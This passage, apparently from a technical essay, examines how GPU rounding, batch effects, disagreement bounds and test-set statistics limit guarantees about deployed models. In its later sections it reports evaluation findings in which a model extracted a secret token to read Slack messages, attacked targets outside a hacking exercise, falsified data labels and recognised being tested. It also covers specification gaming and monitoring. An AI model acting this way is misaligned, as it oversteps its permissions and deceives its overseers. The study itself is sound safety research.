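The 9.15 points are less alarming given that AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy in bfloat16 varied by about one point, or five answers, although over 90% of its responses differed somewhere between configurations. In binary32, only 2.2% of its responses differed. Response lengths also varied in bfloat16, with an average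 standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per AIME'24 problem.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens at random and averaged accuracy over several runs. These runs give weaker evidence on rounding. With 64 runs per AIME'24 problem, the first model's accuracy varied more in binary32 (0.74 points) than in bfloat16 (0.37), which the researchers attribute to the small number of problems.

### Batch sizes and near-ties

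A GPU carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with a routine called a kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that multiplying the same two bfloat16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that are identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying outputs, which is that a GPU's many parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order.

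Servers, however, process requests from several users together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests in a batch affects how a kernel splits its sums into blocks. Yuan and colleagues give an example of how this can change a result. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. If the kernel adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

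A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different answers because other people were using the service. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that varying load is the main reason almost all language-model services are nondeterministic. Servers that use CPUs or Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same probability. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration. In another configuration, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ completely. A digit classifier makes only one decision per image, so a changed decision doesn't affect later ones.

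### Making the runs agree

Computing in binary32 removes most of the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to binary32 just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full binary32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged. Near-ties are less likely to flip at higher precision, but they still can.

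Batch-invariant kernels split every sum in the same way however many requests arrive, so batch size no longer affects the result. LMSYS added them to SGLang, its software for serving language models, building on Thinking Machines Lab's replacements for matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step. They are slower than ordinary kernels, which adapt to the batch to process more requests. *The hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* calls this trade-off fundamental. Results may still differ between two types of GPU, because these kernels only remove the effect of batch size.

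*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that reduces disagreement between outputs computed in different number formats but that does not guarantee identical outputs. The method needs no retraining and adds less than 4% to response time on an A10G GPU for batches of up to four.

### Checking results within a tolerance

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, accept that honest machines will differ and check whether they differ by too much. Their protocol is for customers who pay somebody else to run an open model and want to know that the provider did not substitute a cheaper one. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, input and output. Anyone can recompute the result, and if it differs too much, a dispute proceeds as follows:

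1. The provider divides the computation into consecutive parts, and the challenger picks the earliest part whose outputs differ by more than a set threshold.
2. They divide that part again, and continue until one operation remains, with inputs that both sides accept.
3. If the provider's output for this operation is outside a theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, a small committee can recompute the operation and vote, using stricter thresholds based on measurements.

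To set the stricter thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operation and tripled them. For two transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

A dishonest provider can exploit the looser bounds. Yao and colleagues simulated a provider that slightly alters intermediate results to change the model's prediction. With bounds that hold for every possible rounding error, up to 12.6% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model. These figures fell to 2.4% and zero with the bounds the protocol uses, which assume that rounding errors are independent and random. No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, and none of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute.

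The settings that TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger has to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once. Users have to trust that most of the committee is honest, and new hardware or software may need new measurements.

Two machines that pass these checks can still give different labels, because a permitted difference can change the outcome of a near-tie. Yao and colleagues suggest a tie-break rule fixed in advance, such as choosing the alphabetically first of the tied options. But if the rule treats any gap below a certain size as a tie, two machines can still give different labels when the gap is close to that size.

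### Cross-backend tests in Lean-based training code

The Lean proofs in *TorchLean* do not cover its GPU kernels. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a book with accompanying training code, narrows this gap by generating GPU instructions from the same Lean data structure that its proofs describe. The compiler and the floating-point hardware have not been proved correct, so the project uses two independent compilers, starts from the same weights and data with each, and compares the results.

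For a simple digit-recognition network, the losses at the first training step agreed to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ between a CPU and an AMD GPU. One compiler gave identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. For a convolutional network, the losses agreed only to about 10⁻⁴, because the network averages some 100,000 numbers at a time and the compilers add them in different orders. These comparisons cover the first step, and small differences could grow over a full training run.

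The project also proves limits on rounding error, but they are far too loose to show that a label stays the same. For the simple network, the theorem limits the change in any score to 5,100, while the largest change measured between binary32 and binary64 was 0.000016. Rounding can also push a neuron's input across zero, which switches the neuron on or off, but this did not happen in any of 29.5 million cases.

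### The disagreement rule

Suppose a developer has bounded the true error of program g, and wants a bound for program r, which runs the same weights on another machine. The inequality that related MLCert's TensorFlow and extracted networks applies here too. Writing p for true error and d for the probability of disagreement on a new input,

p(r) ≤ p(g) + d.

The rule makes no assumption about why the programs differ, so it applies equally to a new GPU, a different batch size or coarser weights. It can be pessimistic, because some disagreements turn a wrong answer into a right one or into another wrong one. The exact difference in true error is

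p(r) − p(g) = Pr[ only r is wrong ] − Pr[ only g is wrong ],

but estimating it requires correct labels. To estimate d, one only has to run both programs on the same inputs and compare their answers.

If the probability of disagreement is d, the chance of seeing no disagreements on n independent inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a failure probability η gives

d ≤ 1 − η^(1/n).

With 10,000 inputs and η = 0.001, the limit is about 0.07%. Five disagreements among the 10,000 would raise it to about 0.16%, by the exact binomial calculation that Langford recommends for test errors.

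The failure probabilities of the original bound and a check on a new machine add together. MLCert bounds the true error of its 2-bit network at about 23%, with a failure probability δ of one in a billion. Checking 10,000 inputs on the new machine without finding a disagreement would add 0.07 percentage points to that bound, but the combined failure probability would then be about one in a thousand. Keeping the check's failure probability at one in a billion as well would add 0.21 points instead.

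The inputs must be independent draws from the distribution that the original bound covers, and they must not have influenced either program. Training images are unsuitable because training tends to increase the winning score's lead on them, so near-ties are rarer than on new images. If a developer adjusts the deployed program until it agrees with the original on a set of inputs, that set no longer gives a valid bound.

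For language models, the rule's usefulness depends on what counts as disagreement. Comparing whole responses would make it useless for the bfloat16 model on MATH500, where over 90% of responses differed between configurations. If most of those differences are in the working, comparing only the final answers would give a much smaller d and still require no labels.

### Measuring the deployed program instead

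A developer who has labelled test data can skip the disagreement rule by running the deployed program on that data. For the digit classifier, this means running 360 images on the new machine. Someone using MLCert could also measure training accuracy again with the deployed program.

The disagreement rule is useful when the labels are unavailable or new ones are expensive, and when a company supports many devices and can collect unlabelled inputs cheaply. Both methods have to use the actual deployment environment. Otherwise, they could miss a network like those Szász and colleagues built to behave differently when the arithmetic changes.

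If the answer depends on the other requests in a batch, the deployed program's output is r(x, c), where x is the input and c is everything about the batch that affects the arithmetic. The program's true error is then an average over both x and c, so measurements made at night, when batches are small, may not apply to a busy afternoon. To get a valid bound, the developer has to sample c as it occurs in service, and should take only one request from each batch, since requests in the same batch share the same c.

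Another option is to run each input at every batch size the server uses and count a disagreement if any answer differs from g's. If traffic affects the answers only through batch size, the resulting bound holds for any pattern of traffic, but each check takes many more runs. With batch-invariant kernels, one run per input is enough.

### Certifying one network through another

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, apply the same inequality to two networks with different weights. They want to bound the true error of an ordinary network that is too large for a description-length bound, without changing that network. They train a second network, the surrogate, that has a good bound of its own, and add to that bound a limit on how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled inputs.

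The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which the original networks had test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%, respectively. All the bounds in the table hold with at least 99% probability.

| Method used to bound the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset and testing on the rest | 1.78% | 17.36% |
| Description length | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Training on a subset chosen by the algorithm Pick-To-Learn | 3.88% | 57.13% |

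On CIFAR-10, the surrogate with a short description has a bound of 20.15%, and its disagreement with the other network adds about 15 points. The two networks disagree often because the surrogate is considerably less accurate, with a test error of 14.95%.

Bazinet and colleagues used about 10,000 images to measure disagreement in each experiment. If they had also used the labels, a test-set bound for the original networks would have been about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on CIFAR-10. The method is therefore mainly useful when there are plenty of new inputs but few new labels.

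The approach works better when the two networks are versions of the same model. Bazinet and colleagues reduced the weights of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to fewer bits and had them classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. With 4-bit weights and the better quantisation method for each model, the limit on disagreement between the 4-bit version and the original was about 2%. The 4-bit version's true error is therefore at most about two percentage points above the original's, even though both versions are too large for a useful description-length bound. With 2-bit weights, performance dropped sharply.

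Developers can also train the surrogate to imitate the original on the unlabelled inputs, but then those inputs are no longer fresh. To account for this, Bazinet and colleagues apply another union bound over all possible surrogates, so a longer description of the surrogate also increases the disagreement term.

### Charging for behaviour instead of weights

The disagreement rule compares particular programs. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) instead groups all programs that behave alike and uses the size of the group to tighten a description-length bound.

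An implementation here means the weights together with the rules for using them, including the precision of activations (the numbers passed between layers) and of the key-value cache. The cache stores numbers called keys and values for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them. Two implementations with identical weights can compute different functions. With the same GPT-2 weights, storing keys in 8 bits and values in 4 gave the same predictions as a 16-bit cache 95.8% of the time. Storing keys in 4 bits and values in 8 takes the same memory, but agreement fell to 85.1%.

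Conversely, rounding can make implementations with different weights behave identically. A bound based on the number of bits in the weights still counts these implementations separately, a weakness that made 64-bit thresholds seem so hard to learn.

Let the prior ν give each implementation e a share ν(e). All implementations with the same loss on every allowed input form a group, and the complexity charge for a behaviour g is

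K(g) = −ln( sum of ν(e) over all implementations e with behaviour g ).

Adding shares together makes the charge smaller. With probability at least 1 − δ, every behaviour satisfies

KL( measured loss ‖ true loss ) ≤ ( K(g) + ln(1/δ) ) / m

whenever its true loss is above its measured loss, where m is the number of examples and losses lie between 0 and 1. The proof is the usual union bound, except that it divides δ among behaviours rather than among implementations.

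Eamaz and Soltanalian give an example with three equally likely implementations, whose weights are (−1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, +1). Suppose the first two have the same loss on every input and the third does not. Identifying the first implementation takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Identifying its behaviour takes exactly one bit less, log₂(3/2) or about 0.585 bits, because that behaviour has two-thirds of the probability.

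They then tried every 3 by 3 weight matrix in a tiny network with 125 possible inputs. With weights of −1 or +1, there are 512 matrices, and allowing either 4-bit or 8-bit activations gives 1,024 implementations. Three of these behaved identically, so the charge fell from 10.000 bits to log₂(1,024/3), or 8.415 bits. With weights of −1, 0 or +1, there are 39,366 implementations. Ten behaved identically on the task they chose, so the charge fell from 15.265 to 11.943 bits.

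Eamaz and Soltanalian prove that a different prior could achieve the same reduction by listing only one implementation for each behaviour. In practice, it is hard to identify which implementations are duplicates. A partial list of duplicates still gives a valid bound, because missing some can only make the penalty larger.

### The cost of independent probes

For larger models, checking every input is usually impossible. Implementations that agree on a sample may still differ elsewhere, so Eamaz and Soltanalian test them on new inputs, which they call probes. They then add the limit on the average difference in loss to the bound. If they find no differences on n probes, this limit is 1 − η^(1/n), as in the disagreement rule.

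One experiment shows why the probes are necessary. For each of three small language models, the researchers tried 256 combinations of precision for weights, activations, keys and values. In each model, between 18 and 29 combinations gave the same four-token continuation as the 16-bit version on all 256 sample texts, and treating them as one group saved 4.2 to 4.9 bits. But on 97 to 127 of 8,192 new texts, at least one combination in the group gave a different continuation. The resulting upper limits on the disagreement rate were 1.5% to 1.9%, above the researchers' target of 1%.

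Merging lowers the bound only if the saving in bits outweighs this added term and a slightly larger confidence term. In one test with 20,000 probes, merging saved 12 bits and lowered an error bound from 2.87% to about 2.05%. In another, with a different loss and 4,000 probes, the same saving was far too small, because it would have taken 122.7 bits to keep the bound from rising.

### Results on language models

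Eamaz and Soltanalian obtain useful bounds for complete language models, but only for very small ones. Six versions of a four-layer model with 9,472 parameters learned to pick out one of eight tokens. The model stores the numbers that represent each token in binary16 but rounds them more coarsely before the first layer, so many binary16 patterns produce exactly the same input to the rest of the network. The researchers counted these patterns exhaustively, so this bound needs no probes.

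For one version, merging removed 3,206 of 53,632 bits and lowered the error bound from 6.8% to 6.4%. The model made no mistakes on 20,000 held-out examples, which alone gives a test-set bound of about 0.015% at δ = 0.05.

Six versions of a similar model with 11,072 parameters predicted the next character in Shakespeare. The bounds on their loss were between 5.04 and 5.36 bits per character. Their measured loss was 3.3 to 3.6, and guessing uniformly among 65 characters would give 6.02. Merging improved the bounds by only 0.5% to 1.3%. Versions with 4-bit activations had more duplicates, but those with 8-bit activations had lower losses and better bounds. The guarantee covers only the 1,115,362 passages in one fixed text, and a model this small could be run on all of them.

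For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the researchers considered only single changes to weights in one layer. When they started from the trained model, merging lowered bounds on a ranking error from about 8% to about 7%. When they counted all the bits in that layer's two feed-forward matrices, the bounds were 100%, and so vacuous.

The results on larger models limit disagreement, not true error. In OLMoE-1B-7B, Eamaz and Soltanalian selected 27,550 output-layer weights whose signs could change in any combination. They chose weights whose combined effect should be too small to change the winning token, even if every sign change worked against it. They could not guarantee this for four of 8,192 new texts with an 8-bit cache, or for six with 4-bit values. The probability that any of the 2^27,550 combinations changes a required prediction is therefore at most 0.22% and 0.26%, respectively.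 For SmolLM2-1.7B, with 21,874 such weights, the limits were 0.12% and 0.29%.

By the disagreement rule, these percentages also limit how much the changes can raise the rate of wrong predictions. They apply to changes of sign under a fixed cache format. The definition of an implementation does not include the order of additions, so moving one of these models to a different GPU would still require comparing its outputs separately.

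## What a bound on average error says about a model in use

Suppose the program in use, including its floating-point arithmetic, is exactly the one whose errors were measured. MLCert uses 40,000 test images to bound the average error of its 16-bit digit network. With probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ over the draw of those images, the network's average error over the distribution they came from is then at most 5.9%. The probability, the average and the distribution each limit what a user can conclude from this bound.

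### The draw, the average and the loss

A smaller δ does not make a network safer. With δ = 0.05, the same network and images give a bound of 4.9%. Also, δ covers only bad luck in sampling. The chance that somebody mislabelled the images, or collected them from the wrong source, is surely far greater than one in a billion, so nobody should put the chance that the whole conclusion is wrong that low.

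The bound applies to the average error over all inputs, so the network can still do very badly on one group of them. If sevens make up a tenth of the images, the network could misread 59% of the sevens and still have an average error of 5.9%. The error within a group is at most the bound divided by the group's share of the inputs. For a group that makes up less than 5.9% of the inputs, this limit is above 100% and gives no information. A separate test on 4,000 sevens would bound the error on sevens at about five percentage points above the measured rate.

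Even the best current models can do much better on some kinds of question than on others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. A model passed a group if it answered each of the four questions correctly four times. Gemini 4 Hydrogen passed 69% of all groups, 93% of those on mathematics and algorithms, and 48% of those on vision.

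Whoever computes a bound also chooses the loss. An error rate counts every mistake equally, although misreading the first digit of a payment usually costs more than misreading the last. The theorem works for any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer can give more weight to more harmful mistakes, but only for kinds of harm that somebody thought to measure. For example, the accuracy bounds that Zhu and colleagues computed for language models limit how often an answer fails an automatic check, so a model that passes the check without doing the task counts as correct. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit their scoring in this way, and found that the rate rises slightly with the amount of reasoning.

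### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), the formula used earlier for two programs that never disagreed. The table gives this limit as failures per million uses.

| Tests without a failure | δ = 0.05 | δ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,991 | 20,510 |
| 40,000 | 75 | 518 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 20.7 |

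So a perfect score on 40,000 tests, with δ at one in a billion, still allows an error rate of 0.052%. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass all 40,000 tests 96% of the time. No statistical method can remove this limit without further assumptions, because a sample with no failures carries very little information about error rates well below 1/n.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra produced a new final turn for each task, with another model simulating the tool responses. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of the turns (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. Severity 3 covers actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

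The monitor flagged nothing at severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent, the upper limits at δ = 0.05 would be about 835 flags per million tasks at severity 3 or above, and 55 at severity 4. A rate of 55 per million is not obviously negligible for an agent that handles millions of tasks. These limits apply to flags rather than misbehaviour, so they are too low if the monitor misses cases.

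### When the inputs change

A bound proved for one distribution P implies something about another distribution Q if the two are close. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. "The model gets this example wrong" is such an event, so

error under Q ≤ error under P + total variation distance between P and Q.

At a distance of 0.1, a bound of 6% becomes 16%. The error can come close to that. Suppose 90% of the inputs still come from the old source, while the other 10% come from a new source and the model gets them all wrong. The error is then up to 0.9 · 6% + 10%, or 15.4%.

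The inequality is useful when a developer knows that most of the traffic is unchanged, but much less useful when a small change affects every input. If a new camera adds a faint tint that no old image had, the distance is 1 and the bound is 100%, even though the classifier may work as well as before. Estimating the distance from samples of images or text is also impractical without strong assumptions about how the distributions differ.

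A model's accuracy can fall on new data even when people try to match the original test conditions. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. The accuracy of existing image classifiers fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling margins of one or two points would not have covered these drops, which the researchers attributed mainly to slightly harder images.

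A bound on a language model's average error may no longer hold if its instructions change. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A bound computed with the more explicit instructions would have been far too low for the runs without them.

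### Test sets used more than once

Picking the best of 1,000 models fixed in advance adds only about ten bits to a test-set bound, but the correction is much larger if the developer uses each result to design the next model. If the developer learns only whether each model beat the previous best, 1,000 rounds can produce up to 2^1,000 histories. Each history could lead to a different model, so the union bound adds 1,000 bits instead of ten, and the margin becomes √((693 + 21)/80,000), or 9.4 points. MLCert uses the same calculation but counts bits of weights rather than bits of feedback.

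That is a worst case, and developers who aren't trying to overfit probably come nowhere near it. Recht and colleagues found that gains in accuracy on the old test sets generally came with even larger gains on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop in accuracy, one would expect smaller gains on the new sets. Still, nobody can derive a valid margin from a public benchmark without knowing how its results influenced the model. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private partly for this reason.

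### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, so they could behave differently in the two. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests (413) and real use (333), and asked questions that led the models to classify each one. They report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did better than its predecessors.

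These scores imply a large distance between the two kinds of transcript. If the total variation distance is d, then at any threshold the share of tests correctly identified exceeds the share of real transcripts mistaken for tests by at most d. This limits AUROC to 1 − (1 − d)²/2. A score of 0.89 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.53, which would raise a 6% bound to 59%. Part of the distance comes from subject matter, since 44% of the real transcripts but 24% of the tests showed agents at work. With a distance this large, the inequality can't rule out a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that one occurs.

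Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Taken at face value, this gives an upper bound of about 0.26% on the rate at δ = 0.05. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

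Other evaluators have made similar decisions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. For the same reason, Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), omits full results from scenarios involving blackmail and murder.

It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link this recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier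 models did, but with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness expressed in the reasoning explains the improvement, though the models could have recognised tests without saying so.

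### Errors over many steps

If each step an agent takes has a probability of at most p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is at most Tp, by the union bound. With p at 0.052%, the limit for 1,000 steps is 52%. If the failures were independent and occurred at exactly that rate, the chance would be about 40%.

Failures are rarely independent, as the results from *Humanity's First Exam* show. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. If its failures had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in 70% of the groups, but it did so in 92.4%, mainly because it tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Failures on different questions in a group were close to independent. Across the 12 best models, the share of groups passed was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than it would have been if failures on different questions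 had been completely independent.

Small differences in single-try accuracy still become much larger on whole groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups. The five best models scored 96 to 98% on single tries but passed only 85.8% of the groups on average. These figures are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

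For an agent, even the limit Tp depends on a condition that is easy to miss: p must bound the failure rate on the inputs that the agent meets at each step, and its own earlier actions help to determine those inputs. Suppose the tests covered only situations reached by correct actions. After one mistake, the agent may be in a situation unlike any of them and fail at every step from then on. The chance that a mistake has happened by step t is at most tp, so the expected number of mistakes in T steps can be as high as

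p + 2p + … + Tp = pT(T + 1)/2.

For 100 steps at 0.052%, this is about 2.6 mistakes, against 0.05 if mistakes did not affect later inputs.

Each task in OpenAI's replay started from a fixed conversation, often one produced by another model, and Astra supplied only the final turn. The 0.063% figure therefore does not account for how Astra's own earlier choices would have changed the situations it faced later.

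The statistical solution is to treat a whole task as one example. If an agent completes 40,000 independent tasks without a failure, the limit of 0.052% applies to each task, however many steps it takes. Checking steps one at a time does not fully replace testing whole tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents, describes one study in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

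### Restoring a guarantee after a change

If the mix of inputs has changed in a known way, a developer can reweight the old test data. Suppose 1s make up a tenth of the test images but three-tenths of the digits in use. Giving each mistake on a 1 a weight of 3, and every other mistake a weight of 7/9, produces an unbiased estimate of the new error. Because the weights go up to 3, Hoeffding's margin triples, from 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for 40,000 images. The method assumes that the weights are right and that the images of each digit look the same as before. It can't correct for kinds of input missing from the test data.

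A fresh random sample from actual use avoids both assumptions. Once someone has labelled it correctly, the ordinary test-set bound applies. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges hold only while the monitored model and its prompts stay fixed, so they need such a sample after either changes. Sampling real traffic also removes most of the problem of models recognising tests, provided that the sampling does not alter the model's input. The bound covers the period the sample came from, and applying it to a later period assumes that the two are similar.

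Developers can also keep sampling and check the error rate repeatedly. Each check is another chance of a misleading result, so the checks must share δ. The kth check can use δ/(k(k + 1)), because these shares add up to δ. At the thousandth check, with δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.4 times as wide as for a single check on the same number of cases.

Suppose a model's error rate rises from 6% to 16%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single check would typically need about 150 labelled cases from after the change to establish that the rate is above 6%, and the thousandth in a series of checks would need about 840. With the inequality for dependent data that Lotfi and colleagues applied to tokens, monitoring still works when the error rate drifts or earlier outputs influence later inputs, but the bound then applies to the average error over the cases already seen. Monitoring limits how long a problem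 goes unnoticed, and it needs prompt labels and someone with the authority to switch the model off.

### Proofs as safety evidence

Some researchers want to rely on proofs much more heavily than this. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Such a proof can cover every case in the model, including those an adversary would search for and a test would miss.

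MLCert's bound has a similar structure. The unknown distribution takes the place of the world model, the loss is the specification, and Rocq is the verifier. Bagnall and Stewart suggested using such bounds in proofs about brake controllers. They list poisoned training data, interference with the sampling and drift in the inputs as problems their theorem does not cover.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong proofs about AI in the physical world cannot be obtained in the near term, because proofs apply to symbols and the models that connect symbols to the world are approximate. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but proved nothing about the landing. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed,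 and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson thinks the modelling problem is far worse for threats involving people. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The starting data are missing too, since mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes. Even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer would have to inspect the hardware to know that it was the machine in the proof, and a chatbot's users could not inspect it.

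A comment on Dickson's essay objects that the essay attacks an exaggerated version of the proposal. Proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens is much easier than proving that every sequence it makes is harmless. This seems right, but the narrower proof would not rule out harmful sequences missing from the list. Hatfield-Dodds similarly dismisses proofs about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but supports verified software as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other safety work.

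Later publications mostly accept this division. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, and its 2026 edition still lists formal verification as a subject for research. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that complete guarantees may be unattainable in complex systems, though particular properties could still be proved. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs for the software around a model, such as a proof that an agent can reach only approved systems. It predicts that such proofs will take much less effort with AI coding agents. Dickson had already granted that AI would help prove theorems, but doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification.

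*Containment Verification* (2026) takes the narrower approach of proving properties of the framework through which an agent acts, whatever the model inside it outputs. The guarantee involves no distribution or δ, but it requires every external action to pass through the verified interface, and it covers a formal model of the framework rather than the Python program that runs. A badly written specification can also pass all the checks while leaving the system unmonitored. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found this problem to be general, since tools that translate ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong.

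### The brake controller in numbers

Suppose the brake controller has stopped the car correctly in 40,000 independent test stops. With δ at one in a billion, it may still fail in up to 518 stops per million. A car that stops 50 times a day makes 18,250 stops a year, so this bound allows more than nine failures per car per year. To guarantee at most one failure per million cars per year, the developers would need about 380 billion test stops without a failure.

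A change in conditions makes the bound much weaker. If 1% of stops in use are on snow and none of the test stops were, the limit rises from 0.052% to about 1.05%, or 10,500 failures per million stops. The choice of loss also matters. Bagnall and Stewart's lemma would use the network's expected error. If that is the average shortfall in braking force, the brakes could fail completely at one stop in a hundred without exceeding a limit of 1% of full force.

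These figures are upper limits, and the real controller may be far better. But a proof of safety can use only the limit, and at this level the lemma is too weak to show that the car stops reliably. A simpler program could give a stronger guarantee by overriding the network and applying full braking force whenever the distance to an obstacle fell below the stopping distance calculated from the car's speed. A proof that it does so would hold for every output of the network, on any distribution of inputs. The engineers would still depend on the distance sensor, the brakes and the formula for stopping distance, which is different on snow.
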